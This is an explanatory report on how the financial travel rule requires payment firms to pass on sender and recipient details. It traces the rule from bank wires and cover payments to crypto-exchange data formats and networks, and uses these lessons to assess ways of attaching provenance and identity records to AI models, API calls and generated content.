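# Making Provenance Information Travel with AI Models, API Calls and Generated Content: Lessons from the Financial Travel Rule

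## What the travel rule is and what an AI version would require

The travel rule is a requirement in anti-money-laundering law for firms that move money for customers, such as banks and crypto exchanges. A firm that forwards a payment must obtain specified details about the sender and the recipient, keep them on record, and pass them to the next firm in the chain. The international version comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards and assesses countries against them. FATF adopted it in October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, to help fight terrorist financing, according to *The FATF's Revised Travel Rule*, a post from CGAP, a research group that works on access to finance.

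FATF's standards take effect only when national regulators write them into domestic rules, and the national versions differ. FATF lets countries relax the requirements for payments below a threshold of at most 1,000 dollars or euros, while the American rule starts at $3,000, according to Mondaq's *FATF Revises AML Standards for Certain Funds Transfers*. FATF revised the standard, Recommendation 16, in June 2025, and the changes are due to take effect by the end of 2030 (FATF, 2025). In June 2026, it was still inviting comments on the accompanying guidance (FATF, 2026). The duties described below come from the earlier text unless otherwise stated.

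Several laws, technical standards and proposals would do something comparable for AI. Some cover provenance metadata, a record of where a model or a piece of content came from and what people did to it afterwards. Others cover identity metadata, a record of which person, organisation or AI agent (a program that uses a model to act on someone's behalf) stands behind a request or an item. In both cases, as in banking, the party that has the information is often not the party that needs it, and others handle the item in between.

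### Following one payment

Suppose Maria, a customer of a crypto exchange in Lisbon, sends €5,000 worth of a crypto asset to Daniel, who has an account at an exchange in Singapore. A third firm relays the transfer. FATF calls Maria the originator and Daniel the beneficiary. Her exchange is the ordering institution, his is the beneficiary institution, and the firm in the middle is an intermediary. The roles would be the same if Maria had wired euros from a bank. FATF calls a business that holds or transfers crypto assets for customers a virtual asset service provider, or VASP.

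FATF's *Updated Guidance for a Risk-Based Approach* (2021) gives the fullest account of who does what, in a table of the duties of ordering and beneficiary VASPs. The version below adds the intermediary and the checks for missing details. Those checks come from the underlying text on bank wires, which CFATF, FATF's Caribbean counterpart, reproduces in *Recommendation 16*.

| Duty | Ordering institution | Intermediary | Beneficiary institution |
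|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Both parties' details, from its customer | Whatever arrives with the transfer | Both parties' details, from the ordering institution |
| Verify | The sender's details | No duty to verify | The recipient's details |
| Send | Both parties' details, before or with the transfer | Everything it received, to the next firm | Nothing further |
| Keep | A record of both parties' details | A record of what it received | A record of both parties' details |
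| Check | Recipient against sanctions lists; suspicious activity | Missing details; sanctioned names; suspicious activity | Sender against sanctions lists; missing details; mismatches with its own records; suspicious activity |

The Lisbon exchange needs Maria's name, her account number or wallet address, and one further identifier, which can be her address, a national identity number, a customer number, or her date and place of birth. It also needs Daniel's name and his account number or wallet address. Below the 1,000 threshold, names and wallet addresses (or a transaction reference number) are enough, and nobody has to verify them unless something looks suspicious.

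Each exchange verifies its own customer's details. The Lisbon exchange can ask Maria for documents, so it must confirm that her details are right. It has never dealt with Daniel and takes his name from Maria, though it must still compare that name with sanctions lists. Daniel's exchange in Singapore already knows who he is and can check whether the name and account number it received match its files. It may assume that the Lisbon exchange verified Maria's details. FATF calls information "required" when every element has to be present, and "accurate" when someone has verified it. Maria's details must be present and verified when the Lisbon exchange sends them, while Daniel's need only be present.

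This arrangement spares each firm from investigating strangers, but it works only if the firm at the other end has verified its own customer. The Singapore firm can rely on Maria's name because Portuguese law requires the firm there to verify it and a supervisor enforces that requirement.

The intermediary must keep all the information it receives with the transfer. If technical limits prevent this, it must keep a record of that information for at least five years. Under the bank-wire text, it should also take reasonable measures to identify transfers that lack the required details, without holding each payment for manual review. FATF's 2025 revision puts more emphasis on this part of the chain. It specifies who must put information into the payment message and who must ensure that it stays unchanged, and it defines the chain as starting with the institution that receives the customer's instruction.

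An ordering institution must not execute a transfer if it lacks the required details. Intermediaries and beneficiary institutions do not have to refuse an incomplete transfer automatically, but they must have risk-based policies for deciding when to execute, reject or suspend it and how to follow up. Two firms could therefore treat the same incomplete payment differently and both comply.

### A separate message that must arrive on time

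A bank wire is a message, so it can include the customers' names. A crypto transfer is an entry on a blockchain, a shared ledger that in many cases anyone can read, so customers' names and addresses written there would be public. FATF lets firms either include the details in the transfer or send them through a separate channel, using any technology that lets both the sending and receiving firms meet their obligations.

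When the details travel separately from the transfer, the ledger can complete the transfer even if the message never arrives or nobody has screened the names. FATF suggests that the receiving firm either put the customer's wallet on hold until screening is complete, or take the assets into its own wallet and release them to the customer afterwards. Separate transmission also means that the sending firm has to work out which institution, if any, controls the destination address. In 2021, FATF knew of no technical method that could reliably identify the institution from the address alone. FATF calls vetting that institution counterparty due diligence.

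FATF is much stricter on timing. Firms must send the details "immediately", which the guidance defines as before the transfer or at the same moment. They may send them in batches, but not after the transfer, because a sanctions check cannot freeze money that has already gone. As an exception, a firm that reasonably believes its counterpart will not keep the data safe may withhold customers' details and still make the transfer, provided that it judges the money-laundering risk acceptable and has an alternative procedure that supervisors can review.

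Domestic bank wires allow a lighter arrangement that is worth considering for AI. The ordering bank may send just an account number or other traceable reference if it can supply the full sender information within three business days of a request. The payment carries a pointer to the record, which stays with the ordering bank. This saves space and exposes less personal data, but it is useful only while that bank still exists, has the record and responds to requests.

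### Three things that might carry a record

In AI, the item that moves could be a model, a request or a piece of content. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for AI agents, separates the provenance of the agent itself (which model it uses, what data it was trained on, who deployed it) from the provenance of what the agent produces. A scheme that handles one well may not cover the other at all.

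Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Suppose a laboratory posts a model's weights on a hosting site. A second developer trains the model further on medical text and uploads the result under a new name. Someone else compresses that version to run on a laptop, and a company that supplies hospitals builds the compressed copy into a product. The supplier would want to know the model's lineage, meaning which earlier models it descends from and what changed at each step. If the laboratory later found a fault in the original, the supplier could use the lineage to learn that the fault might affect its product.

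An API call is a request that software sends to a model running on someone else's servers. For example, an app's maker might buy access to Anthropic's Claude through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for models. The user deals with the app, the app's maker has an account with Google, and Google hosts a model that Anthropic built. Google and Anthropic learn the user's identity only if someone passes it on, and the user learns which model answered only if the app discloses it. A platform like Google's can already check and record what passes through it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of ways to govern models while they are in use, describes how Google runs its own classifier for suspected child abuse imagery on pictures sent to Claude, separately from Anthropic's filters, and stores prompts to designated models, and their responses, for 60 days.

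*AI Identity* notes that OpenAI embeds a signed record in images generated by DALL·E 3, following the C2PA standard. C2PA is the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry body that calls such records Content Credentials and the record itself a manifest. Suppose the person who made an image crops it in an editing program and posts it on a social network. A reader saves a copy and forwards it through a messaging app to a cousin, who wants to know whether it is a photograph. By then, four pieces of software have handled the file, and any of them could have dropped the record.

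### What the technical tools can show

Proposals for AI rely on four basic tools that are often misunderstood. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report on ways to authenticate images, audio and video, found general confusion about the purpose and limits of such methods and called for urgent education.

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same string, and even a tiny change gives a different one. Someone who downloads model weights can compute their hash and compare it with the one the developer published to check that the files are identical. The hash does not show who made the file or which model it was derived from, because the hash of a modified model, such as the medical version in the example above, does not resemble its parent's. A hash is also only as reliable as the place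 where the reader finds it. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* gives the example of SPDX, a common format for listing software components. SPDX 2.3 files carry a hash but no signature, so an attacker who replaces the software can replace the hash as well.

A digital signature closes that gap. The signer uses a secret key to compute a value from the file or record, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this data and that nobody has changed it since. To link the key to a name, the reader relies on a certificate, in which an authority vouches that the key belongs to a particular person or company. Neither the signature nor the certificate shows that the signed claim is true. Young and colleagues stress that trust in a signed statement, such as one saying that a picture came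 from a camera, depends on trust in the signer.

FATF lists key pairs and certificates among the technologies that crypto firms could use to comply with the travel rule. These protect the message and identify the firms that exchange it, but Maria's name is credible because her exchange had a duty to check her documents. An AI scheme that adopted signatures without a similar duty would deliver claims intact, but recipients wouldn't know whether anyone had checked them.

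Embedded metadata is information stored in a file alongside the content, such as the time and camera settings in a digital photo. It can be detailed and easy to read, but anyone can edit it. A signature makes edits detectable but does not prevent someone from deleting the whole record. A file with no metadata might be a genuine photograph, a screenshot, or a generated image processed by software that discards metadata.

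Software embeds a watermark in the content itself by slightly changing the pixels or sound, usually too faintly for people to notice, and a matching detector finds it. Designers can make a watermark robust, so that it survives some alterations, or fragile, so that mild changes break it. Detection shows only that the watermark is present, not that the content is misleading. Failure to detect one does not show that a human made the content, since many generators may use a different watermark or none. Text is harder to watermark than images because paraphrasing can defeat the known methods and short passages give a detector little evidence. Another risk is what Young and colleagues call a reversal attack, in which someone manipulates these signals to make authentic material look synthetic or synthetic material look authentic.

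Watermarks hold little data, so they often carry only a reference number that leads to a fuller record elsewhere, as an account number does in a domestic wire. Young and colleagues favour this combination of watermark and stored record. If a platform strips the manifest from an image, a surviving watermark can lead the reader to a stored copy of the signed record. As with the bank's records, someone has to maintain that store and let outsiders query it.

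### Who has proposed this already

AI policy proposals have borrowed from financial regulation before, though mostly from a different rule. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require cloud companies to verify the identity of customers who rent very large amounts of computing power, and to report high-risk ones. Banks call this a know-your-customer check. The provider verifies identity at a single point and sends information to the government when it has something to report. The core of the scheme does not require providers to pass a customer's identity on with each job, and the proposal focuses on the training of models rather than their later use.

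Ansari considers three monitoring regimes that might guide the governance of AI models in use, namely drug safety, aviation and FATF's. He judges FATF's to be structurally the closest because it works transaction by transaction through regulated intermediaries. He concludes that identity checks are feasible at very large scale if it is clear who the intermediaries are, that reporting thresholds need regular adjustment, and that the regime copes with evasion only because countries built institutions to coordinate. He does not propose a travel rule for AI, and he notes that a model running on its user's own machine has no intermediary to regulate.

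Work on AI agents that handle money explicitly draws on the travel rule. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security for agents that buy, sell and pay, suggests that anti-money-laundering rules imply an exchange of provenance information in the style of the travel rule when one agent transfers funds to another. The *StableX Know Your Agent (KYA) Framework* (2026), from MetaComp, a payment company licensed in Singapore, applies FATF's requirement directly to agents: when an agent starts a transaction or deals with another agent, "the same verified information must travel with it". MetaComp is describing its own framework and inviting others to adopt it, so the document is evidence that the idea is in circulation but not that it works. The extension is also modest, because the payment still runs between financial institutions and the agent is one more party for them to identify.

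No published proposal appears to base provenance requirements for model weights or generated content on the travel rule. The comparison in the following sections is mostly original and has to be tested case by case.

### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to each episode in the rule's history and to each AI case.

1. Who attaches the information? For payments it is the firm that takes the customer's instruction. For a model that four parties have altered in turn, the first developer cannot describe the later changes, so the duty would have to fall on several people, some of them anonymous.
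2. In what format? A record that the next party's software cannot read is of little use to it, even if every word is correct.
3. How does the sender find the next party and decide whether to trust it? This matters most when the data travels separately or contains something private. Someone who posts a file for anyone to download has no next party to look up, and the problem moves to the recipient, who must decide which signers to believe.
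4. What must intermediaries preserve? A hosting site, a cloud platform or a social network may have good reasons to compress or convert what passes through it. The duty could cover the original record, a pointer to it, or merely a log kept by the intermediary.
5. What does a recipient do when the information is missing? Banks may execute, reject or suspend. A social network that rejected every image without credentials would also turn away honest photographs from cameras that do not produce them, and Young and colleagues warn against letting authentic media lose credibility simply because it has no provenance record.

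## Bank wires: how identifying information was dropped and restored

Banks in the United States have had to pass on customers' details with wire transfers since 1996, and FATF made this an international standard in 2001. For years afterwards, intermediary banks in many international payments still did not see those details. Some message formats had no room for them, a common settlement method sent them by a different route from the money, and at least one large bank deliberately deleted them. Keeping the details in place required a dedicated message field, a particular firm responsible for filling it in, and penalties for removing its contents. These measures were introduced separately over about thirty years, and banks are still working on the fields.

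### The first rule and the length of a message

In January 1995, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) published the American travel rule, *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations* (1995), which covered banks and other financial firms that send money for customers. A companion rule, issued jointly with the Federal Reserve Board, required the same firms to record certain information about transfers of $3,000 or more, which is also the travel rule's threshold. The companion rule also required them to verify the identity of people who took part in a transfer without holding an account, as FinCEN explained when it amended both rules the following year.

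The rule was due to take effect on 1 April 1996, but banks were still converting to a longer message format on Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for transfers between banks. Until they had all converted, some payment orders would be too short to hold all the required details. The banking industry noticed this only after the public comment period had closed, according to the Federal Register's *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations* (1996). FinCEN changed the rule to allow for the problem and moved the start to 28 May. Space was still an issue in 2010, when FinCEN's *Revision of the 1997 Guidance “Funds ‘Travel’ Regulations”* took account of another expansion of the Fedwire format.

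FATF's first version of the travel rule, Special Recommendation VII of October 2001, required the sender's name, address and account number to stay with the transfer throughout the payment chain. It required no information about the recipient. In 2012, FATF replaced it with Recommendation 16, which added the recipient's name and account number. FATF extended the requirement to crypto firms in 2019.

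### Payments that went around the banks in the middle

The 2001 text was written as if every payment were one message that each bank passed to the next, but many international payments did not work that way. Suppose Maria, the customer in the earlier example, has a bank account in Lisbon and wants to send $5,000 to Daniel's account in Singapore. Their banks hold no accounts with each other, so the dollars have to move through New York, where each bank has a correspondent, meaning a bank that holds dollars for it and makes payments on its behalf.

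Maria's bank could send the customer message through both correspondents in turn, and every bank in the chain would read it. The alternative was a cover payment, which the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of banking supervisors from many countries, describes in detail in *Due diligence and transparency regarding cover payment messages* (2009). The codes below are message types on Swift, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions.

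1. Maria's bank sends a customer message, an MT 103, directly to Daniel's bank. It contains both customers' details and a note that the money will arrive separately.
2. Maria's bank sends a bank-to-bank message, an MT 202, to its own correspondent in New York with an instruction to pay Daniel's bank. This message does not mention Maria or Daniel.
3. The correspondent pays the New York bank that holds dollars for Daniel's bank, using another MT 202 or the local clearing system.
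4. That second New York bank credits the account of Daniel's bank and notifies it.
5. Daniel's bank credits Daniel, sometimes before the dollars have arrived if it has a strong relationship with Maria's bank.

Banks did this for ordinary commercial reasons. It cost less, and they did not have to wait for offices in several time zones to open. But the New York banks moved the money without knowing whose it was, so they could not check the customers' names against American sanctions lists and had little basis for judging how risky the Lisbon bank's business was. If a customer was on an American list but not on those in Portugal and Singapore, the payment could go through without any of the banks noticing. The Committee also saw a risk that some banks would choose this method to hide names.

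Maria's bank sent her details to Daniel's bank, as the rule intended, and nobody deleted anything. FATF's standards at the time did not deal directly with the second message. The same thing could easily happen in AI if, for example, a reseller sent a record of a customer's identity straight to a model's developer while the cloud platform in between handled only the request.

To restore the missing information, two industry bodies, the Wolfsberg Group and the Clearing House Association, proposed common standards for payment messages and a new Swift format for cover payments. The Basel Committee backed the proposals in October 2007, and Swift planned to introduce the format, the MT 202 COV, in November 2009. The new format has fields for the sender and recipient, which the originating bank fills with the details from the MT 103. Swift rejects the message if any of these fields is blank. In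 the example, both New York banks would now receive Maria's and Daniel's names.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision also said that the banks in the middle have to screen those names against the lists that apply in their own countries. They may rely on the sending bank's screening where national law permits, but they stay legally responsible for the result. The Committee did not expect them to judge whether a payment fit Maria's usual habits, since she is not their customer.

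Software can reject a blank field immediately, but a useless entry, such as "one of our clients" in place of a name, is harder to catch. To find such entries, the Committee told intermediaries to review messages after processing them and to ask the sending bank for the missing details. If the same bank kept sending poor data or refused to explain it, the intermediary was to consider restricting or ending the relationship, and to tell its supervisor. Losing the relationship was a serious threat even without a fine, because a bank that cannot find a correspondent in New York has trouble sending dollars.

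A bank could still evade the new format by sending a customer's payment as a plain MT 202, as if it were moving its own money. The Committee therefore told banks not to choose a message type in order to hide information from other banks, and it asked supervisors to check for this. It also told banks not to omit, delete or alter details for that purpose. These expectations applied only "as soon as technically feasible", so, as in 1996, the duty took effect only once the format was available.

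### Deliberate removal at Lloyds

A mandatory field does little to stop a bank that wants to hide a name. From as early as 1995 until January 2007, Lloyds TSB, a British bank, removed customers' names, bank names and addresses from payment messages on their way to the United States, according to the Department of Justice's *Lloyds TSB Bank Plc Agrees to Forfeit $350 Million* (2009). It did so in Britain and Dubai, for customers from Iran, Sudan and other countries under American sanctions. Lloyds called this "repairing" or "stripping", and did it to get the payments past the filters at American banks, which processed more than $350 million in transactions they might otherwise have blocked or rejected. The U.S. Treasury Department (2009) traced the practice to a policy Lloyds developed in the mid-1990s at the request of its Iranian bank customers.

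In January 2009, Lloyds agreed to forfeit $350 million, half to the United States and half to New York County. It accepted responsibility under two-year deferred prosecution agreements, in which prosecutors file a charge but drop it later if the company keeps to the terms. The Treasury's sanctions office counted at least 4,281 transfers, worth nearly $37 million, that apparently broke sanctions rules between June 2003 and August 2006. It settled with Lloyds in December 2009 for $217 million, which it treated as already covered by the earlier payment. Lloyds also had to review its policies and a statistically significant sample of its dollar payments each year for two years, with an independent third party overseeing the work.

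The Department of Justice charged Lloyds with one count under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind many American sanctions, and the Manhattan District Attorney's case was about false business records. Neither settlement was for breaking the travel rule. According to the announcement, reproduced in Iran Watch's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement with Britain's Lloyds Bank for Violations of Sanctions* (2009), Lloyds admitted falsifying the records of banks in Manhattan between 2001 and 2004. The New York banks had stored what they received, so an edit made in another country made their files wrong.

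The penalty was possible because other laws made the missing names legally important, and because Lloyds needed American banks to move dollars. It also depended on proof that the bank had acted deliberately. A similar penalty in AI would apply to a reseller that removed a customer's identity to get around a ban, but probably not to a social network whose software discards metadata while compressing photographs.

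### Splitting an address into fields

Even an honestly completed field may be hard for the next bank's software to read. Swift's older formats let banks write an address as lines of free text. If a customer lives on Cuba Street in Wellington, a sanctions filter may stop the payment because it cannot distinguish the street from the country. The newer standard, ISO 20022, has separate labelled fields for items such as town and country. FATF's *Draft Recommendation 16 Guidance for consultation*, published in June 2026, defines structured data as data in which each required item has a dedicated field and is not combined with others in free text.

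Swift (2026) reported in August that more than 98% of payment instructions on the network now use the new format, ISO 20022. The cover message has also moved to it, and the Bank of England's *ISO 20022* page lists the message under its new name, pacs.009 COV.

The addresses inside the messages have changed much more slowly. Swift had planned to stop accepting unstructured addresses after 14 November 2026 and to require either a fully structured address or a hybrid one, which has the town and country in their own fields and allows free text for the rest. In April, 61.2% of payments still had an unstructured address for the payer, and 62.9% had unstructured information for the recipient, according to Swift's *ISO 20022 in bytes for payments*.

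In March, Swift had insisted on the deadline and said it would not provide a fallback, because address information has to come from the place where the payment starts. By August, large parts of the industry in every region were still not ready, and several national banking communities had formally asked for more time. Swift postponed the change on 27 August and promised an update on the timetable by December. The central banks that run domestic payment systems followed. The Bank of England postponed its entire November 2026 standards release, including changes to CHAPS, a British payment system, to keep its messages compatible with everyone else's (*Delay to the November 2026 RTGS standards release*, 2026). The Federal Reserve moved its Fedwire release to November 2027, according to RedCompass Labs, a payments consultancy (*Swift delays ISO 20022 structured address deadline*).

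The delay created extra work for banks that had prepared on time, because recipients can insist on good data only when most senders can supply it. Some of these banks had set their systems to reject unstructured addresses, and RedCompass Labs advised them to loosen those checks so that payments from slower banks would not get stuck.

Swift could retire an old message type, but it could not supply a customer's town if the sending bank had never recorded it separately. Similarly, a site that hosts AI models could require uploaders to name the parent model, but only the person who modified the model may know which one it was.

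### What the 2025 revision requires

FATF's June 2025 revision responded to changes in who handles payments. Newer companies take customers' instructions and pass them to banks, so the bank holding an account may not see the whole chain. A company may also collect money through one country's domestic system and pay it out through another's, which makes an international payment look like two local ones. FATF now treats a payment as one chain from the customer's instruction to the recipient's account or cash payout. Converting the money to another currency along the way does not start a new chain unless the customer gives a new instruction.

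Each version has required more details to accompany an international payment. The table shows the requirements for payments between individuals that exceed the threshold of 1,000 dollars or euros.

| Version | About the sender | About the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Special Recommendation VII (2001) | Name, account number, and address or a substitute such as an identity number | Nothing |
| Recommendation 16 (2012) | Name, account number, and address or a substitute such as an identity number | Name and account number |
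| Recommendation 16 (revised 2025) | Name, account number, address and date of birth | Name, account number, country and town |

For companies, the required details also include an official identifier, if they have one. FATF no longer requires national identity numbers or customer numbers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary of the revision. If a person's papers are incomplete, FATF allows a year of birth in place of a full date, and a country and town in place of a full address. FATF decided not to require place of birth because it is harder to verify, but the ISO 20022 message format combines date and place of birth in a single field. FATF expects to work on an update to the standard so that banks can send the date alone.

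The revision also adds a requirement that the recipient's bank look for signs that an international payment above the threshold is going to the wrong person. This is meant to address fraud, which 90% of the countries FATF has assessed identify as a major money-laundering risk. A swindler might persuade Maria to send money to an account she thinks is Daniel's, and her bank would not notice because it gets his details from her. The receiving bank can compare the name and account number with its records, monitor the account for unusual activity, or use a service that checks the details before the payment is sent.

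Checking the recipient's name against a bank's own files may improve data quality more than another rule about fields would. In the cover-payment era, the names mattered mainly to investigators and sanctions officers. The check will find mistakes in ordinary payments, which customers have a reason to want fixed.

The old FATF text was commonly read as requiring every payment to be checked against sanctions lists as it passed through. The revision also leaves the method of checking to national rules. For instant payments, the European Union now requires banks to check their own customers against its lists at least once a day, and again whenever a list changes, instead of screening each transaction. This works if every bank in the chain checks its customers against the same lists. But the New York banks in the cover-payment example had to apply a list that the banks at either end might not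 use.

FATF normally expects its changes to apply immediately, according to CGAP, so the end-2030 deadline allows an unusually long transition. The guidance gives system updates as one reason. In October 2025, FATF published the method it will use to assess whether countries comply (FATF, 2025).

### Incomplete payments and the companies that carry messages

The non-binding June 2026 draft guidance gives examples of how to treat a payment with missing details. If Maria gave her bank only Daniel's name, without his account number or his town and country, the bank should suspend the payment until she supplied them, and refuse to make it if she could not. A bank in the middle has more choice. It might let a payment through if a system had cut off part of a long name, hold one while it asked a question, or reject one from a bank that repeatedly left out details without a good reason. It can look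 for missing details with automatic checks or by sampling payments afterwards.

FATF also worries that if banks demand too much information, people without standard documents or addresses could lose access to payments. It therefore treats a payment that uses a permitted fallback, such as a year of birth, as complete, and says supervisors should discourage banks from rejecting it. *Getting the Financial Action Task Force's Travel Rule Right*, from the British research institute RUSI, welcomes the plans but also warns that, without safeguards, they may undermine access to the financial system. An AI rule could cause similar harm if platforms treated every incomplete record as a sign of bad faith.

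The consultation closed on 21 August 2026. BAFT, a trade association for banks, broadly supported the draft but asked for clearer terms and a clearer account of the role of payment infrastructure, according to its *News and Press Releases* page.

Swift's automatic rejection of blank fields accounted for much of the enforcement of the MT 202 COV, but the rule places no duty on companies that only carry messages, because FATF's definition of a financial institution excludes them. FATF can only encourage these companies, and the operators of domestic payment systems, to provide enough fields and avoid truncating data. It asks them to trace where details disappear, particularly in the last stage of an international payment, when a domestic system may have to carry data it was not designed to hold. If a bank or an operator knowingly sends international payments through a system that does not support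 the requirements, the draft suggests that national authorities consider intervening.

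## Crypto transfers: one data format and many incompatible networks

When regulators told banks to pass on customers' details, the banks already had Swift and Fedwire to carry them. Crypto exchanges had no comparable message system in June 2019, when FATF extended the travel rule to them. Within a year the industry agreed on a single format for the details, called IVMS101, but not on how to deliver them. Rival companies and alliances built their own networks, many of them incompatible, so an exchange could have a complete IVMS101 record and no way to send it to the exchange that needed it.

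### A duty that arrived before the tools

To send bitcoin, a person needs only a destination address and an amount. So customers' names had to travel through a separate system, which for the most part nobody had built. Takei and Shudo's *FATF Travel Rule's Technical Challenges and Solution Taxonomy* surveyed the tools available as of March 2024 and found that companies had proposed and developed many of them between 2019 and 2021, in response to the new requirement.

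Bank regulators had twice made allowances for message formats that were not ready, but FATF set the crypto requirement first and expected the technology to follow. In its first progress review, FATF (2020) assumed that crypto firms would have had time to put solutions in place worldwide by its next review, two years after the rule was adopted.

Before two exchanges can send each other data, they need to agree on whether to use the open internet or a private network, where to send messages, how each will prove its identity, and how to encrypt and encode the data. If every pair made its own arrangement, 100 exchanges would need 4,950 arrangements. Takei and Shudo consider this impractical, and most of the industry looked for a shared arrangement instead.

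### What IVMS101 standardises

The data format was the easiest thing to share. Three crypto trade associations set up a working group in December 2019, and more than 130 technical experts took part, according to the interVASP Standards Working Group's *interVASP Messaging Standard 101 (IVMS 101)* page. The group kept FATF and regulators in the United States, Britain, Singapore and Japan informed, and ratified and published the standard in May 2020. Three organisations took over maintaining it in April 2023 and released a revised version, IVMS101.2023, in June 2024.

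The interVASP Standards Working Group's *interVASP Messaging Standards IVMS 101.2023* (2023), the draft of that revision, includes a worked example. Alice Smith, a customer of exchange A, sends one bitcoin to Bob Barnes, who has an account at exchange B. The table shows the main fields. Its last column, on checks, comes from FATF's rules because IVMS101 does not cover them.

| Field | Entry in the example | Who verifies it |
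|---|---|---|
| Sender's legal name | Smith, Dr Alice | Exchange A |
| Sender's address | Weathering Views, 24 Potential Street, Walnut, California 91765, US | Exchange A |
| Sender's customer number and account number | 1002390 and 10023909 | Exchange A, from its own records |
| Recipient's legal name | Barnes, Robert | Exchange B |
| Recipient's account | A bitcoin address | Exchange B |
| Sending exchange | VASP A, with its 20-character legal entity identifier | Exchange B, when it vets exchange A |

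The record leaves out Alice's date of birth because exchange A has chosen her address as the further identifier that FATF requires. In its 2025 revision, FATF asks for both in bank payments. FATF said in 2024 that it would decide after that revision whether to change the requirements for crypto firms too. IVMS101 already has fields for address and date of birth, although it groups date of birth with place of birth, as ISO 20022 does.

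Bob appears as "Robert" because the field is for his legal name. If Alice had typed "Bob", exchange B would have had to decide whether that was close enough to the name in its files.

Software can check a record against the standard's rules, such as that a date of birth must be in the past, a country must have a recognised two-letter code, and a sender must have at least one identifier besides a name. The working group acknowledges that such rules can ensure that a record is complete and well formed, but not that it is correct. For example, an invented address in Walnut would pass. The format also has no place for the results of identity checks, so exchange B has to take those on trust.

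The working group benefited from starting late because it could borrow from ISO 20022. It required the town and country to have their own fields and allowed up to seven lines of free text for the rest of the address. Swift was still struggling to get banks to do this in 2026. The group also planned for names in non-Latin scripts. Its second example is a payment from Xinli Wu, whose name appears in Latin letters and in Chinese characters, with a code for the method of conversion. That payment passes through an intermediary, which the record lists with a sequence number so that the recipient can see the path.

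The revision shows that even a successful format needs upkeep. The draft renames several fields and raises the maximum length of an account number from 100 characters to 512. It also requires each record to state which version of the standard it follows, because software written for the old field names may not recognise the new ones.

IVMS101 is a data model that defines the fields in a record and what may go in them. The working group deliberately left out network protocols, security, storage and any method of identifying the other exchange. The example record has no entry for exchange B because that field is optional. This narrow scope made agreement easier, and an exchange has to convert its customer records into the common structure only once, whichever delivery tool it buys. But two exchanges that both follow IVMS101 can still be unable to communicate if their delivery tools are incompatible.

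### Four ways to deliver the same record

The table, based on Takei and Shudo's survey, compares four delivery systems. The first is an open protocol and the other three are alliances with vetted members, which is the more common model.

| System | Who runs it | Who can take part | How the details travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel Rule Protocol (TRP) | OpenVASP Association, which publishes the specification | Any exchange that implements the specification | Directly to the recipient's exchange, whose location is encoded in a special address |
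| TRISA | An alliance led by CipherTrace, an American blockchain analysis company | Exchanges that pass a due diligence questionnaire | Directly between members, who find each other in a directory and show certificates issued by TRISA |
| TRUST | A group led by Coinbase, an American exchange | Exchanges that pass due diligence | Directly between members, once the recipient's exchange has claimed the crypto address |
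| Sygna Bridge | CoolBitX, a Taiwanese security company, with Elliptic, a British blockchain analysis company | Exchanges that pass due diligence | Through a central server |

TRP solves the problem of timing neatly. If Alice's and Bob's exchanges both used it, the payment would go as follows.

1. Bob gets a "Travel Address" from exchange B. It is a string of characters that contains the web address where exchange B accepts customers' details.
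2. Bob gives the string to Alice, who enters it at exchange A.
3. Exchange A decodes it and sends both customers' details to exchange B.
4. Exchange B either replies with the crypto address for the payment or refuses the transfer.

Exchange A does not know where to send the bitcoin until step 4, so the details always arrive before the bitcoin does. An AI developer could do the same with a reseller by issuing a customer's access key only after the reseller has supplied that customer's details.

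The drawback is that exchange B has to issue these special addresses and its customers have to use them instead of ordinary ones. Several early tools relied on special identifiers, but newer ones do not actively promote them. Takei and Shudo take this as a sign that it is hard to get everyone involved to cooperate. They could not tell how widely exchanges use TRP.

TRUST works with ordinary addresses. It publishes little about its design, so Takei and Shudo relied mainly on a white paper that its predecessor, the US Travel Rule Working Group, released in October 2020. In that design, exchange A posts the destination address on a bulletin board that only members can see. Exchange B recognises the address as its own and claims it. Exchange A then confirms the claim, sends the bitcoin, and sends the customer details directly to exchange B, so the names never appear on the board.

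TRISA's certificates let exchange A confirm that it is talking to exchange B, but as of March 2024 they did not help exchange A discover that Bob's address belonged to exchange B. TRISA left members to choose their own method for finding an address's exchange and seemed to favour blockchain analysis, which infers an address's owner from past transactions.

Sygna Bridge connects exchanges through a central server. Exchange A asks exchange B for permission through the server and makes the transfer only after B answers. Members need just one connection, but they all depend on the company that runs the server.

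VerifyVASP, another commercial network, was developed by Upbit, a South Korean exchange, and Chainalysis, an American blockchain analysis company. Its server queries members to find which one controls an address, and the two exchanges then communicate directly. Unusually, exchange B also sends Bob's details back to exchange A. The travel rule does not require this step, but the returned details let exchange A compare the name Alice typed with the name exchange B has verified, much like the recipient checks that FATF's 2025 revision introduced for banks.

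### Tools that did not meet the rule

Buying one of these tools did not guarantee compliance. FATF (2023) described the tools' common shortcomings in its annual update on crypto regulation, and FATF (2024) recalled that many tools had not fully met its standards. A common fault was that they did not send the details immediately. Late details undermine sanctions checks and make it harder for exchanges to vet each other before money moves. Some of the faults remained in 2024.

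The design in the American working group's white paper illustrates the timing problem. If exchange B was slow to claim Bob's address, exchange A would send the bitcoin anyway and pass on the details later. FATF has since made clear that this is not allowed. Takei and Shudo suggest fixing the problem by requiring every member to answer within a fixed time and having exchange A wait that long. They could not determine whether TRUST had adopted this fix.

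Limited coverage was a second weakness. The working group's system initially supported only bitcoin and Ethereum's currency, while the travel rule applies to all crypto assets. Takei and Shudo found that support for other assets still varied from tool to tool. Industry representatives told FATF that some tools work better for transfers between individuals than for transfers involving professional traders and brokers.

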